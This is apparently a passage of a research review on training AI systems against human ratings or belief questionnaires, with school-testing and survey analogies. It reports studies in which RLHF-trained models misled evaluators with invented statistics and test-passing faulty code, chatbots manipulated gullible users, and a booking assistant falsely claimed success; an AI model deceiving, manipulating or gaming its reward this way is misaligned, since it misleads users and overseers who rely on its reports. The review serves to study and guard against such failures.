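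A researcher could test the explanations within Band and colleagues' setup by training four writers, with and without the penalty for drift, under either the logarithmic reward or the confidence reward. Readers would then answer the expected question about each paragraph, along with several held-out questions on the same topic, such as where the boy lives and who leads the mutiny. If answers to the held-out questions get worse only without the penalty, staying close to the starting model was protecting them. If they get worse only under the confidence reward, the logarithmic scoring rule was protecting them. They might also get worse for all four writers, since neither reward counts answers to the held-out questions.

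## Studies of systems trained on people's ratings and opinions

Developers usually train chatbots on people's judgments of the replies, and several studies have measured how this training affects the people who judge. A buyer who rates the seller five stars is reporting that they liked the conversation, not what they believe about the house, and nobody compares the stars with the facts. A seller trained on ratings therefore gains from any pleasant falsehood the buyer doesn't notice. With a belief score, a falsehood about the garage would lower the seller's reward if the questionnaire covered the garage.

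Studies of systems trained on people's ratings can show whether the systems learn to sway people's judgments and whether people notice. This matters for beliefs that the questionnaire omits and for influence on how people answer it. The studies can't show that training a seller on a belief score would lead it to lie about the facts the score covers.

### Evaluators who approved more wrong answers

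*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared people's judgments of models' work before and after the models were trained on human feedback, using two tasks with known answers. In one, Llama 2 7B picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, during which they could run it on their own test cases.

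The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students. They judged both versions of each model on 250 questions per task. They didn't know which version had produced an answer, and nobody saw the same question twice.

The training reward came from automatic stand-ins for human judgment. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, a task-specific one trained on people's earlier verdicts on such arguments and a general one trained on the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two models. In the table, the *false positive rate* is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as correct, counting only questions that both versions got wrong.

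| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, so nearly all of the extra approval was undeserved. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. The evaluators hadn't become careless, since they used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's. The trained reading model cited invented statistics that sounded relevant and kept its arguments consistent, while the untrained one sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other.

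Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether their answers were correct. These models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled evaluators far less often. The harm therefore seems to come from rewarding approval, not from reinforcement learning itself.

Wen and colleagues compared the evaluators' verdicts with the truth, which resembles scoring beliefs with one question. The reported confidence is less useful because evaluators could expect to earn more by exaggerating it. When judging programs, an evaluator earned $9 for a correct verdict given with 100% confidence and $1 for a wrong one. At 75% confidence, the payments were $4 and $2, and "unsure" paid $2. Someone who thought a verdict was 60% likely to be right would expect $5.80 from claiming certainty and $3.20 from claiming 75%. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a proper scoring rule, but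 they wanted to discourage evaluators from answering "unsure".

### Two tests out of thirty-four

The programming experiment is unusually similar to a questionnaire that covers only some of what matters. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. These two tests correspond to the beliefs that the questions cover, and the rest correspond to the beliefs they leave out.

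After training, the model wrote incorrect programs that passed all three to five tests an evaluator devised, although it had never trained on those tests. The untrained model's incorrect programs typically failed the evaluator's first test. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the problem's full set of tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set.

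The evaluators' held-out questions didn't reveal the problem because they resembled the training questions, but the full set did. If a seller has trained on "Is there a garage?", a researcher learns little from asking buyers whether they could park a car indoors. Asking whether the garage is wide enough for their car would be a better check.

The trained model's incorrect programs were also more tangled and had fewer separate functions. Evaluators who could not follow the code relied on their tests, which the model had learned to pass. A seller could have a similar effect if its explanations were so hard to follow that buyers could remember only the answers to the likely questions.

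These were small models by current standards, and the programming result comes from ten students. Error rates rose for nine of them, but the increase was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). The evidence from reading is stronger (p = 0.003 for each reward).

### Different behavior for different users

The model in that study had no background information about its evaluators. A chatbot's users reveal a good deal about themselves, and a model may learn to treat them differently. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this using language models to play the users and rate the replies. The study therefore shows what behavior training can produce, but not how often real people would give such ratings.

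The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to be safe. They repeatedly collected conversations, labeled the best-rated and worst-rated ones, and trained the model with KTO on these labels. In one setting, users asked a chatbot for help with problems such as substance abuse. Some users were "gameable", meaning they rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the harmful habit. Their descriptions suggested they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot.

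When only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage the harmful behavior in conversations with them and gave the others appropriate advice. It also learned to do this when the users' descriptions differed in ways other than saying who was gullible. Standard tests of toxicity and of *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them regardless of the facts, showed no difference from the original model.

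An average belief score could also miss an agent that treats a few observers differently. Suppose a seller informs 98% of buyers well but only coaches the other 2%, who readily follow hints. If an independent check finds squared errors of 0.01 in the large group and 0.81 in the small one, the average is still an excellent-looking 0.026. Researchers should therefore examine the worst results and what those buyers have in common. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about paid annotators and so can't target them individually. An observer who has just talked with the agent doesn't have this protection.

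Williams and colleagues also tried to remove the harmful behavior. Mixing in standard safety data, up to 75% of the total, reduced it only slightly but improved the model's scores on safety tests. They also used a second language model to reject harmful conversations before training. This partly worked, but it changed how a ticket-booking chatbot deceived users. In this task, the booking tool fails, the user can't see the error, and users dislike hearing about it. The chatbot trained without the filter learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Filtering stopped this lie, but the chatbot instead raised doubts about the trip, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York. A designer who penalizes one way of influencing answers should likewise check whether the agent has found another.

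### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A milder case occurred in a deployed system. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It suspected that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

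Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the update.

Several things changed at once, so the case can't show how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI also reported no measurement of what users came to believe. Users may enjoy flattery and still hold accurate beliefs, or learn from a blunt reply they disliked. The case does show that ratings from real users can agree with a developer's automated tests while both miss a serious fault.

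### Rating the advice after learning the outcome

When customers rate an assistant's advice about a purchase, their ratings ordinarily depend on how they expect the purchase to turn out, and the assistant can influence that expectation. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called hindsight simulation, in which raters learn how the purchase turned out before they rate the advice, because they can judge it better once they know the outcome.

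Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 to a customer and an unsuitable one −1. An assistant falsely claims that a television has 8K resolution, which the customer requires, and the customer becomes 90% sure of it. The customer now expects a value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so an immediate rating is likely to be high. After the customer learns that the television lacks 8K, the value is −1, and the false claim no longer helps the assistant.

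Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and sometimes harmful, so a language model simulates the customer's decision and its result. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation can remove the incentive to deceive, as long as its errors don't depend on what the assistant told the customer. This condition would fail if the simulator were given the conversation and produced a result that assumed the claim about 8K was true. One precaution is to leave the conversation out of the simulator's prompt.

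In the main experiments, Llama-3.1-70B simulated the customers, the outcomes and the ratings. The assistant could see the features of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. When the assistant was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while the real value of customers' decisions fell below zero. Both rose when it was trained on hindsight ratings.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people each shop with one of two trained assistants. Participants could ask about the feature they needed or the price, and received replies the assistants had generated in advance. They rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and all participants rated the assistant again. Finally, buyers could keep or return the product.

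| Assistant trained on | Immediate rating (1–5) | Later rating (1–5) | Value of the decision | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two assistants' immediate ratings are almost the same, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the assistant that served its customers better. Liang and colleagues found that people's immediate ratings correlated with the value of their decisions for the assistant trained on hindsight ratings, but found no significant correlation for the other assistant, as Goodhart's law predicts.

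The hindsight version of Llama 3 8B was trained only on shopping, but it also did somewhat better on unrelated tests. Its average score on a set of tests for invented facts was 0.50, compared with 0.44 for the original model and 0.43 for the version trained on immediate ratings. These tests are a useful held-out check on honesty in general, but they don't measure what customers believe.

An assistant could still exploit what raters don't learn. Customers who buy nothing receive no further information, so a customer who leaves because the assistant wrongly said that no television has 8K doesn't discover the mistake. The assistant could also steer customers toward needlessly expensive televisions. If a customer pays $1,000 when a $500 television has the same required feature, the researchers value the decision at only 0.5, but the buyer learns only that the television meets the requirement,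 not that a cheaper one would have too. Liang and colleagues don't report either kind of exploitation. In simulations where raters received full information about the outcome, ratings matched real value more closely, as one would expect if these gaps in raters' information matter.

A researcher can't use this method unchanged for a belief score, because a buyer who has visited the house and seen that there is no backyard will answer the question correctly whatever the seller said. Revealing the outcome improves a rating, but it prevents the researcher from measuring what the seller taught. The researcher would have to ask about beliefs before the visit and use the buyer's later satisfaction or regret as a separate check. Regret can reveal a false belief that no question covered, such as one about the foundation, if the buyer eventually discovers the fault. Asking again a week later, without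 giving the buyer new information, would show whether the buyer still holds the belief.

### When the target is an opinion

Political persuasion experiments come closer to a questionnaire, because participants answer the same survey question before and after a conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 participants. For some models, the researchers trained a reward model to predict which of several replies would move the participant's stated opinion the most, and the chatbot sent that reply.

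Training of this kind increased persuasion by up to 51%, and instructions on how to persuade increased it by up to 27%. Where these methods made models more persuasive, they also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. Akbulut and colleagues summarize the main finding as the importance of factual richness, meaning that models persuaded mostly by supplying a lot of information, and much less through personalization or greater size. Accuracy may fall because a model that makes more claims to persuade someone runs out of reliable ones.

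An opinion on a policy has no correct answer, so this experiment rewarded only opinion change in one direction. A belief score would penalize claims that made the measured beliefs less accurate, but not doubtful supporting claims about anything else. The loss of accuracy is consistent with multitask theory, since the reward did not depend on accuracy.

AI developers also use set questions to evaluate models before release. The study by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind extends tests that the company had reported for Gemini 3 Pro. Besides the group that read cards, the study had two groups that talked to the model, which had the same hidden goal in both. With one group, the model was instructed to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. With the other, it was not instructed to manipulate and was told not to deceive.

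On public policy, a language model used as a judge found at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of the model's replies to the first group and 8.8% of those to the second. A developer who only counted tactics would have expected the groups to differ in how many people changed their views, but they did not differ significantly. In the health task, the version without instructions to manipulate strengthened people's existing preferences less often than the cards did.

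Results also varied by country. Of 24 comparisons between participants in India and those in Britain or the United States, 22 showed a significant difference. A belief score from one country may therefore be a poor predictor of an agent's effect in another.

Akbulut and colleagues have published their testing protocols and materials for others to use. This makes the evaluation easier to check, but later models may be trained on text about the questions and adapt to them, as the models studied by Højmark and colleagues adapted to documents about a grader.

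Information about the agent can also change what people report. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, some participants saw notices during the conversation that pointed out the assistant's manipulative tactics. Their ratings moved 3.3 points toward the assistant's goal on the 100-point scale, compared with 15.3 points for those who saw no notices. Confidence in final answers did not differ between the two groups. The notices may have helped people resist manipulation. Participants may also have avoided answers that they thought would make them look manipulated, a demand effect as in surveys. The two ratings alone can't separate these explanations, and an agent that talks about its own honesty could exploit the same ambiguity.

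### Predicting how far a person's answer will move

Questioning thousands of people during training is expensive, so a designer will be tempted to have a language model predict their answers instead. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (March 2026) tests such predictions. In its experiment, participants rated a belief statement before and after asking GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conditions, GPT-4o had a hidden goal, which was either harmful, such as selling something, or helpful. Four language models then predicted each participant's second rating from the conversation, the statement and the first rating.

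| Model | Correlation with the actual change | Average size of the error | Average bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 14.3 points | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.44 | 16.6 points | +2.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 15.9 points | +2.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.38 | 15.6 points | −0.1 |

A positive bias means that the model predicted people would move further up the scale than they did. All four correlations are well above chance, but the errors are large. Participants' ratings changed by nearly 16 points on average, so always predicting no change would also give an average error of nearly 16 points. Only GPT-4o clearly did better. Adding the participants' age, personality scores and other personal details made no consistent difference. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may predict better.

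The study takes the correlations as evidence that the conversation contains information about the change. But the models also had the first rating, which limits how far a person can move. Someone who starts at 95 can rise by only five points but can fall by 95. Asking the models to predict from the first rating alone would show how much the conversation adds.

A constant bias in a simulated observer would do little harm in training. If the observer overstates every change by three points, the better of two replies still scores higher. A bias that depends on how the agent talks is worse, because the agent can learn to talk in the way the observer overrates. The study found a difference of this kind in Llama-3.1-70B, whose predictions were significantly less accurate when the assistant had a harmful goal than when it had a helpful one. The size of the other three models' errors did not differ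 significantly between the two goals.

The correlation between simulated observers' answers and people's answers also varied with the assistant's goal. It reached 0.54 for GPT-4o when the assistant used personal details for a harmful purpose, but ranged from 0.18 to 0.34 across the four models when the purpose was helpful. A designer training a helpful, personalized seller with simulated observers would be relying on them where they predicted people's answers least well.

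Automatic checks for manipulation did not predict the changes either. The study used prompts from earlier research to check texts for deception, unfairness or manipulative tactics. The correlations between these checks and the size of the change were all close to zero, except for a general rating of persuasiveness, which had a correlation of 0.14. Such checks may still detect manipulative language well, but they can't replace asking people what they believe.

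## Evidence from school tests and opinion surveys

School authorities have long scored teachers much as a belief score would score an AI seller. Pupils answer questions that the teacher can roughly predict, and the teacher's bonus or the school's reputation depends on their answers. In several places, researchers have compared the results with those from a second test with no reward attached. The second test works like a set of held-out questions, and real pupils, not simulated ones, take both tests.

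### The Texas miracle on two tests

In the 1990s, scores on Texas's state test, the TAAS, rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared these gains with Texas results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to samples of pupils across the country.

Pupils had to pass the TAAS to finish high school, and the scores affected teachers' and principals' evaluations and sometimes their pay. Teachers gave the test to their own pupils. The state published the questions after each round, and the next year's questions were new but closely resembled them. NAEP has no such consequences, and classroom teachers don't administer it. Each pupil answers only a sample of the questions, so the test can cover far more of the subject than one pupil could answer questions on. A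 researcher does the same when drawing two of the five questions about the house for each buyer.

Klein and colleagues express gains in standard deviations, a measure of how widely pupils' scores spread. For comparison, they cite small classes in Tennessee, which raised reading scores by about 0.25. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores in Texas rose by 0.31 to 0.49 on the TAAS, depending on the racial group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of color, roughly in line with the rest of the country. Eighth-grade mathematics showed the same pattern. In fourth-grade mathematics, however, Texas pupils gained 0.25 to 0.43 on NAEP, clearly more than pupils nationwide, though their TAAS gains were still much larger.

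The two tests also gave opposite results on inequality. In fourth-grade reading, Black pupils' average NAEP score in 1998 was a standard deviation below white pupils', and this gap had grown slightly since 1994. On the TAAS, the gap had shrunk to about half that size. Klein and colleagues think it plausible that schools with many poor and minority pupils spent more time on test preparation. A belief score could mislead in the same way if a seller coached mainly the buyers it found hard to inform, because those buyers would appear to be catching up.

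Klein and colleagues do not claim to know why the tests diverged. They consider narrow practice on TAAS-style questions a plausible cause, and teachers in Texas did report spending a great deal of class time on preparation. There are several other possibilities:

- **Different content.** The TAAS followed the Texas curriculum and NAEP a national consensus, so pupils may have improved at things that only the TAAS tested.
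- **Effort.** Pupils may try less hard when a test has no consequences. Klein and colleagues reply that this should lower NAEP scores by about the same amount every year and leave the gains unaffected. But pupils may also have tried harder on the TAAS each year as its consequences sank in.
- **Who took the test.** Texas excluded more pupils with disabilities over time and held more pupils back. This would make even the modest NAEP gains look too large.
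- **A ceiling.** Some pupils got nearly everything right on the TAAS. That would narrow the gap between groups artificially, but it would also hide part of the TAAS gain, so it can't explain why that gain was so large.
- **Cheating.** There were documented cases in Texas. In Chicago, Jacob and Levitt estimate that teachers or administrators cheated in at least 4 to 5% of elementary classrooms each year, and that the rate responded strongly to fairly minor changes in incentives.

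Another RAND team had praised Texas's progress on NAEP earlier the same year, and Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes the two papers as seemingly in conflict. But the earlier team compared states after adjusting for pupils' backgrounds, while the later team compared Texas's gains on TAAS with its gains on NAEP. Even if Texas did better on NAEP than most states, its TAAS gains were still several times larger.

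Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the pupils took the TAAS. School averages on these three tests correlated strongly with one another (0.71 to 0.88), but hardly at all with TAAS averages (−0.07 to 0.21). A school's TAAS average was almost useless for predicting how its pupils would do on another test, even another mathematics test. For individual pupils, the correlations with the TAAS were a more normal 0.42 to 0.53. This pattern is consistent with some schools preparing harder for the TAAS than others, which would distort comparisons between schools more than comparisons between classmates. With only 20 schools, however, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true one of about 0.44. The schools were also unrepresentative, and Klein and colleagues are reluctant to draw conclusions from them.

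### Chicago and the subjects nobody tested

Starting in 1996, Chicago held back pupils who scored too low on a standardized test and put low-scoring schools on probation. Jacob (2005), in *Accountability, incentives and behavior*, found that math and reading scores then rose sharply relative to both earlier trends in the city and other large Midwestern districts. Younger pupils did no better on a low-stakes state exam. His analysis of individual questions suggested that the gains came from test-specific skills and greater effort.

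Jacob also found that teachers shifted away from science and social studies, which carried little weight. Multitask theory predicts the same neglect of beliefs that a questionnaire leaves out. Teachers also placed more pupils in special education and held some back early, which changed who was tested rather than what pupils knew.

### Prizes for teachers in Kenya

Neither the city nor the state chose at random which schools would face the new incentives, so other changes could have affected the results. Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) studied teacher incentives in Kenya, where the schools were chosen at random. A Dutch charity offered prizes to the teachers of 50 primary schools, out of a group of 100, if their pupils did well on the government's district exams or improved on earlier results. The prizes, such as a suit or a tea set, were worth 21 to 43% of a month's salary, and 24 of the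 50 schools won one.

The charity also gave pupils in all 100 schools its own exam, which did not affect the prizes. The table shows the difference between the schools in the program and the other 50. Test results are in standard deviations, and the exam scores are adjusted for results before the program.

| Outcome | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the prize formula | 0.13 | 0.22 |
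| Government exam, pupils who took it | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Charity's exam | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| Share of pupils taking the government exam | +6.4 points | +7.0 points |

In the second year, the program raised scores on the rewarded exam by 0.14, a marginally significant gain, but did not raise them on the unrewarded one. This is weak evidence of a contrast, because the difference between the two exams is not significant and their formats also differed. The government exams were almost entirely multiple choice, while the charity switched most of its questions that year from multiple choice to fill-in-the-blank. Glewwe and colleagues found significantly larger gains on multiple-choice questions than on fill-in-the-blank questions, which suggests that pupils had learned techniques for handling the format, such as guessing instead of leaving a question unanswered. Learning such techniques is close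 to wording exploitation.

Teachers' behavior supports the same conclusion. They were absent about a fifth of the time before the program, and their attendance did not improve. Pupils did not receive more homework, but schools held more exam preparation sessions. After the prizes ended, schools in the program lost their advantage on the formula used to award them.

About two thirds of the second-year rise in the formula score came from pupils who would otherwise have skipped the exam. The charity in Kenya had assigned very low scores to absent pupils so that teachers would not keep weak pupils away, which made persuading enrolled pupils to attend an easy way to raise the average. A belief score that ignores buyers who skip the questionnaire creates the opposite incentive, because a seller could raise its average by annoying confused buyers until they leave without answering. The charity's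 rule would remove that incentive, provided that a missing answer scores worse than a guess.

Incentives sometimes produce broader gains. Twaweza's *KiuFunza Teacher Incentives in Public Schools* reports that two schemes in Tanzania that paid teachers for test results raised scores by 0.06 to 0.17 standard deviations, depending on the subject and the test setting. On low-stakes tests, the gain was equivalent to a third of a year of schooling. Twaweza evaluated its own program, so independent confirmation would be valuable, but the result fits multitask theory, in which work on one task can make another easier.

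### Professors whose students did worse later

A second test can also come too soon. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, followed 10,534 students at the United States Air Force Academy, where the registrar randomly assigns students to professors in required courses. All professors of a course use the same syllabus and give the same exam, which they see in advance. In mathematics, one professor marks question 1 for everyone and another marks question 2, so a lenient professor can't do much to raise their own students' scores.

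Students must then take further courses that build on the first. Carrell and West could therefore estimate each calculus professor's effect on results in both the introductory course and the later ones. On average, professors who raised introductory results lowered later results. Less experienced professors without a doctorate tended to do better on the introductory measure and worse on the later one. Student ratings correlated positively with professors' effects on introductory results and negatively with their effects on later results. The professor who ranked last for effects on later courses ranked sixth in student ratings and seventh for effects on the introductory course.

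A researcher who had only the ratings and the first exam would have found that they agreed, and might have taken this as confirmation. Orzel, in *Faculty Evaluation Is Really Complicated*, notes that the negative correlation between immediate and later effects is small. Most professors would therefore not change rank as much as the one who came last. But even if the correlation were zero, students' first exam results would be a poor basis for promoting professors.

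The obvious explanation is that some professors taught for the exam while others taught for understanding. But students who struggled in the first course may also have worked harder in the next one, which would make their first professor look better even if the teaching was no deeper. The results also don't separate the effect of time from the effect of new material, because the later courses involved both. The tutoring experiments used unseen problems but tested students immediately. A researcher could separate the two effects by giving some students the original exam again a year later and others a new exam immediately.

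Fading by itself is poor evidence of coaching, because people also forget things they learned honestly. Carrell and West cite work by Jacob, Lefgren and Sims in which only 20% of teachers' effects on test scores lasted into the next year. In work by Kane and Staiger, about half lasted one year and, in mathematics, none lasted two. A researcher who questions buyers again after a month should therefore check whether the trained seller's buyers forget more than those of a plain, honest seller.

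Delaying the questions also has drawbacks. The academy could require its students to continue, but many buyers will not answer a second questionnaire, and those who do may be the ones who liked the house. By then, some buyers will also have visited the house or talked to neighbors. Training would have to wait a month for each reward, so delayed questions are more practical for testing a seller after training than for training one.

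### Answers that move while beliefs stay put

A pupil who wants to please the examiner in a mathematics test still can't give the solution to an equation they can't solve, but a buyer filling in a questionnaire about beliefs can write down any probability.

The Kenyan study contains an example of such misreporting. When Glewwe and colleagues surveyed teachers about the prize program, 75% said they had assigned more homework because of it, but pupils' reports showed no difference in homework between schools with and without the program. The researchers suspect that teachers gave answers that reflected well on themselves, since the survey was presented as a request for feedback on the program.

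A *demand effect* occurs when participants respond to what they think a study is looking for. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2018), Jonathan de Quidt, Johannes Haushofer and Christopher Roth measured how large these effects can be in 11 standard tasks from experimental economics, such as dividing money with a stranger. Some participants read that the researchers expected them to choose higher than they otherwise would, and others read the reverse. The two groups' choices differed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations. When the researchers instead asked for a high or a low choice as a favor, the difference was several times larger.

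The weak hint's effect, 0.13 standard deviations, is small for an ordinary experiment. If buyers' answers about the backyard have a standard deviation of 20 points, it amounts to 2.6 points. However, de Quidt and colleagues gave their hints in a fixed sentence that nobody had selected for its effect. Their tasks also measured choices rather than beliefs about facts. A hint may shift buyers' answers less when they know there is a right answer, or more if they are unsure of it and take the hint as information. In the second case, the hint would also change their beliefs, so its effect would no longer be answer influence.

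Wording can move answers much further. In an experiment published in 1941, Donald Rugg put two versions of a question to similar samples of Americans. When asked whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, 62% said no, but only 46% said yes when asked whether it should forbid them. The two answers mean the same thing, so one would expect the percentages to match. "Forbid" apparently sounds harsher, and people without a firm view avoid it.

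An even larger difference appeared in the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, in the mid-1980s. Roughly a quarter of respondents said the country spent too little on "welfare", but more than 60% said so about "assistance to the poor". The phrases don't mean quite the same thing, since "welfare" suggests particular programs and recipients, so some respondents were probably giving honest answers to two different questions. This resembles the buyer who learns a local meaning of "spacious", except that the survey's writers chose the words. A seller can't edit the questionnaire, but it can talk beforehand about what the words mean.

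### Survey safeguards and their costs

Survey researchers have several defenses against such effects, but all of them assume that respondents have stable habits, which a seller in training may change.

**Reversed items** measure the same belief in opposite directions. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 20% chance that the neighborhood is quiet, but tends to agree with any statement and so adds ten points to every answer. The buyer reports 30% for "quiet" and 90% for "noisy". These add up to 120% instead of 100%, which reveals the habit, and subtracting half of the excess from each answer recovers the 20%. Reversal also exposes a buyer who has memorized "no, yes, no". It does not expose a buyer who follows the hint that attentive buyers call the neighborhood noisy, because that buyer consistently reports 5% for "quiet" and 95% for "noisy". Some people misread reversed questions, especially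 those with a negation, so honest buyers may look inconsistent too.

Asking about each fact in several phrasings protects better against a changed meaning, such as the municipal definition of "quiet". But a questionnaire with room for ten questions can cover only five facts if it asks about each one twice, for example by asking both whether the street is quiet and whether the buyer expects to sleep with the windows open. The researcher can still cover ten facts by giving each buyer only one phrasing per fact, chosen at random, as Rugg's comparison did with groups. This requires more buyers and no longer shows which individuals were misled.

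Different phrasings usually get somewhat different answers even without a seller, as the welfare question shows, so the researcher needs a comparison group. Suppose the answers to the two questions about noise imply a five-point difference among buyers who have read only a neutral description, and a 40-point difference among buyers who talked to the seller. Then the seller has probably changed what "quiet" means to the buyers it talked to. A seller trained on both phrasings can learn to handle both, so the researcher has to keep some phrasings out of training.

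**Open questions** have no answer options that the seller can coach the buyer to choose. A buyer who is asked to describe the house may mention the imaginary backyard, or a worry about the foundation that the researcher never thought to ask about. The Kenyan results support changing the format in general, since the gains were larger in the format that teachers had prepared for. But a buyer who doesn't mention the garage may still know about it. Someone also has to score the descriptions. If a language model does this during training, the seller may learn to get the buyer to use phrases that the model scores well.

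**Neutral interviewers** reduce buyers' wish to please the seller. The Texas test lacked this protection because teachers tested their own pupils. Klein and colleagues recommend using separate measures for individual pupils and for schools, with third parties administering the school measure. Outside interviewers cost money, and buyers may want to please them too. In the experiments by de Quidt and colleagues, the hints came from the researchers, so independence from the seller doesn't remove every demand effect. An anonymous form reduces embarrassment but makes it harder to ask buyers what they meant.

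The researcher can also use the method of de Quidt and colleagues and deliberately try to influence the answers. The researcher tells some buyers that high answers are expected and others that low ones are. If the two groups' answers hardly differ, weak hints from the seller probably don't matter much either. This method requires two additional groups, and the result applies only to hints no stronger than the ones tested.

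For schools, Klein and colleagues suggest drawing questions from banks of thousands and periodically checking gains with an independent test. Carrell and West see their results as support for Barlevy and Neal's proposal to use entirely new questions each time and pay teachers by how their pupils rank against comparable pupils. New questions may be harder or easier than last year's, but that doesn't affect a ranking of pupils who all answer the same ones. This would also work for a seller if the researcher used the same new questions to compare several of its conversations about one house. Someone would still have to write the questions, and even the top-ranked conversation might have informed buyers poorly.

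### From teachers to trained models

The studies in Texas, Chicago and Kenya all found larger gains on the rewarded test than on the other test, although the difference was not significant in Kenya. They support checking an agent with questions that come from a different source and use a different format. They don't show how large the difference would be for an AI system.

Many teachers care about their pupils and would be ashamed to cheat, so their λ in Wang and Huang's model is probably well below 1. A seller has such motives only if earlier training gave it some. Based on motives alone, we would expect stronger Goodhart pressure from the seller than from a Kenyan teacher who could win a tea set.

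The number of attempts matters at least as much. A teacher in Kenya saw at most one rewarded exam a year, and Glewwe and colleagues report that teachers took the program more seriously once they had seen it work. Training gives a seller thousands of conversations. If a hint moves answers by 0.13 standard deviations, it takes about 950 conversations, half of them with the hint, for the difference to be twice its standard error. A training run can gather that much evidence about many sentences at once, which no individual teacher could do for even one. The seller can also combine the sentences that work, whereas survey experiments usually test one change at a time.

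Another difference is that teaching to the test is harmless for a fact such as whether there is a garage, because a buyer who learns the answer knows the fact being tested. A pupil who memorizes an answer has not acquired the skill that the test samples. The school results therefore apply more directly to tutors, whose students have to solve unfamiliar problems, than to a seller whose buyers only need to know five facts. For the seller, the closer parallels are the neglect of science and social studies in Chicago and the survey experiments on wording.
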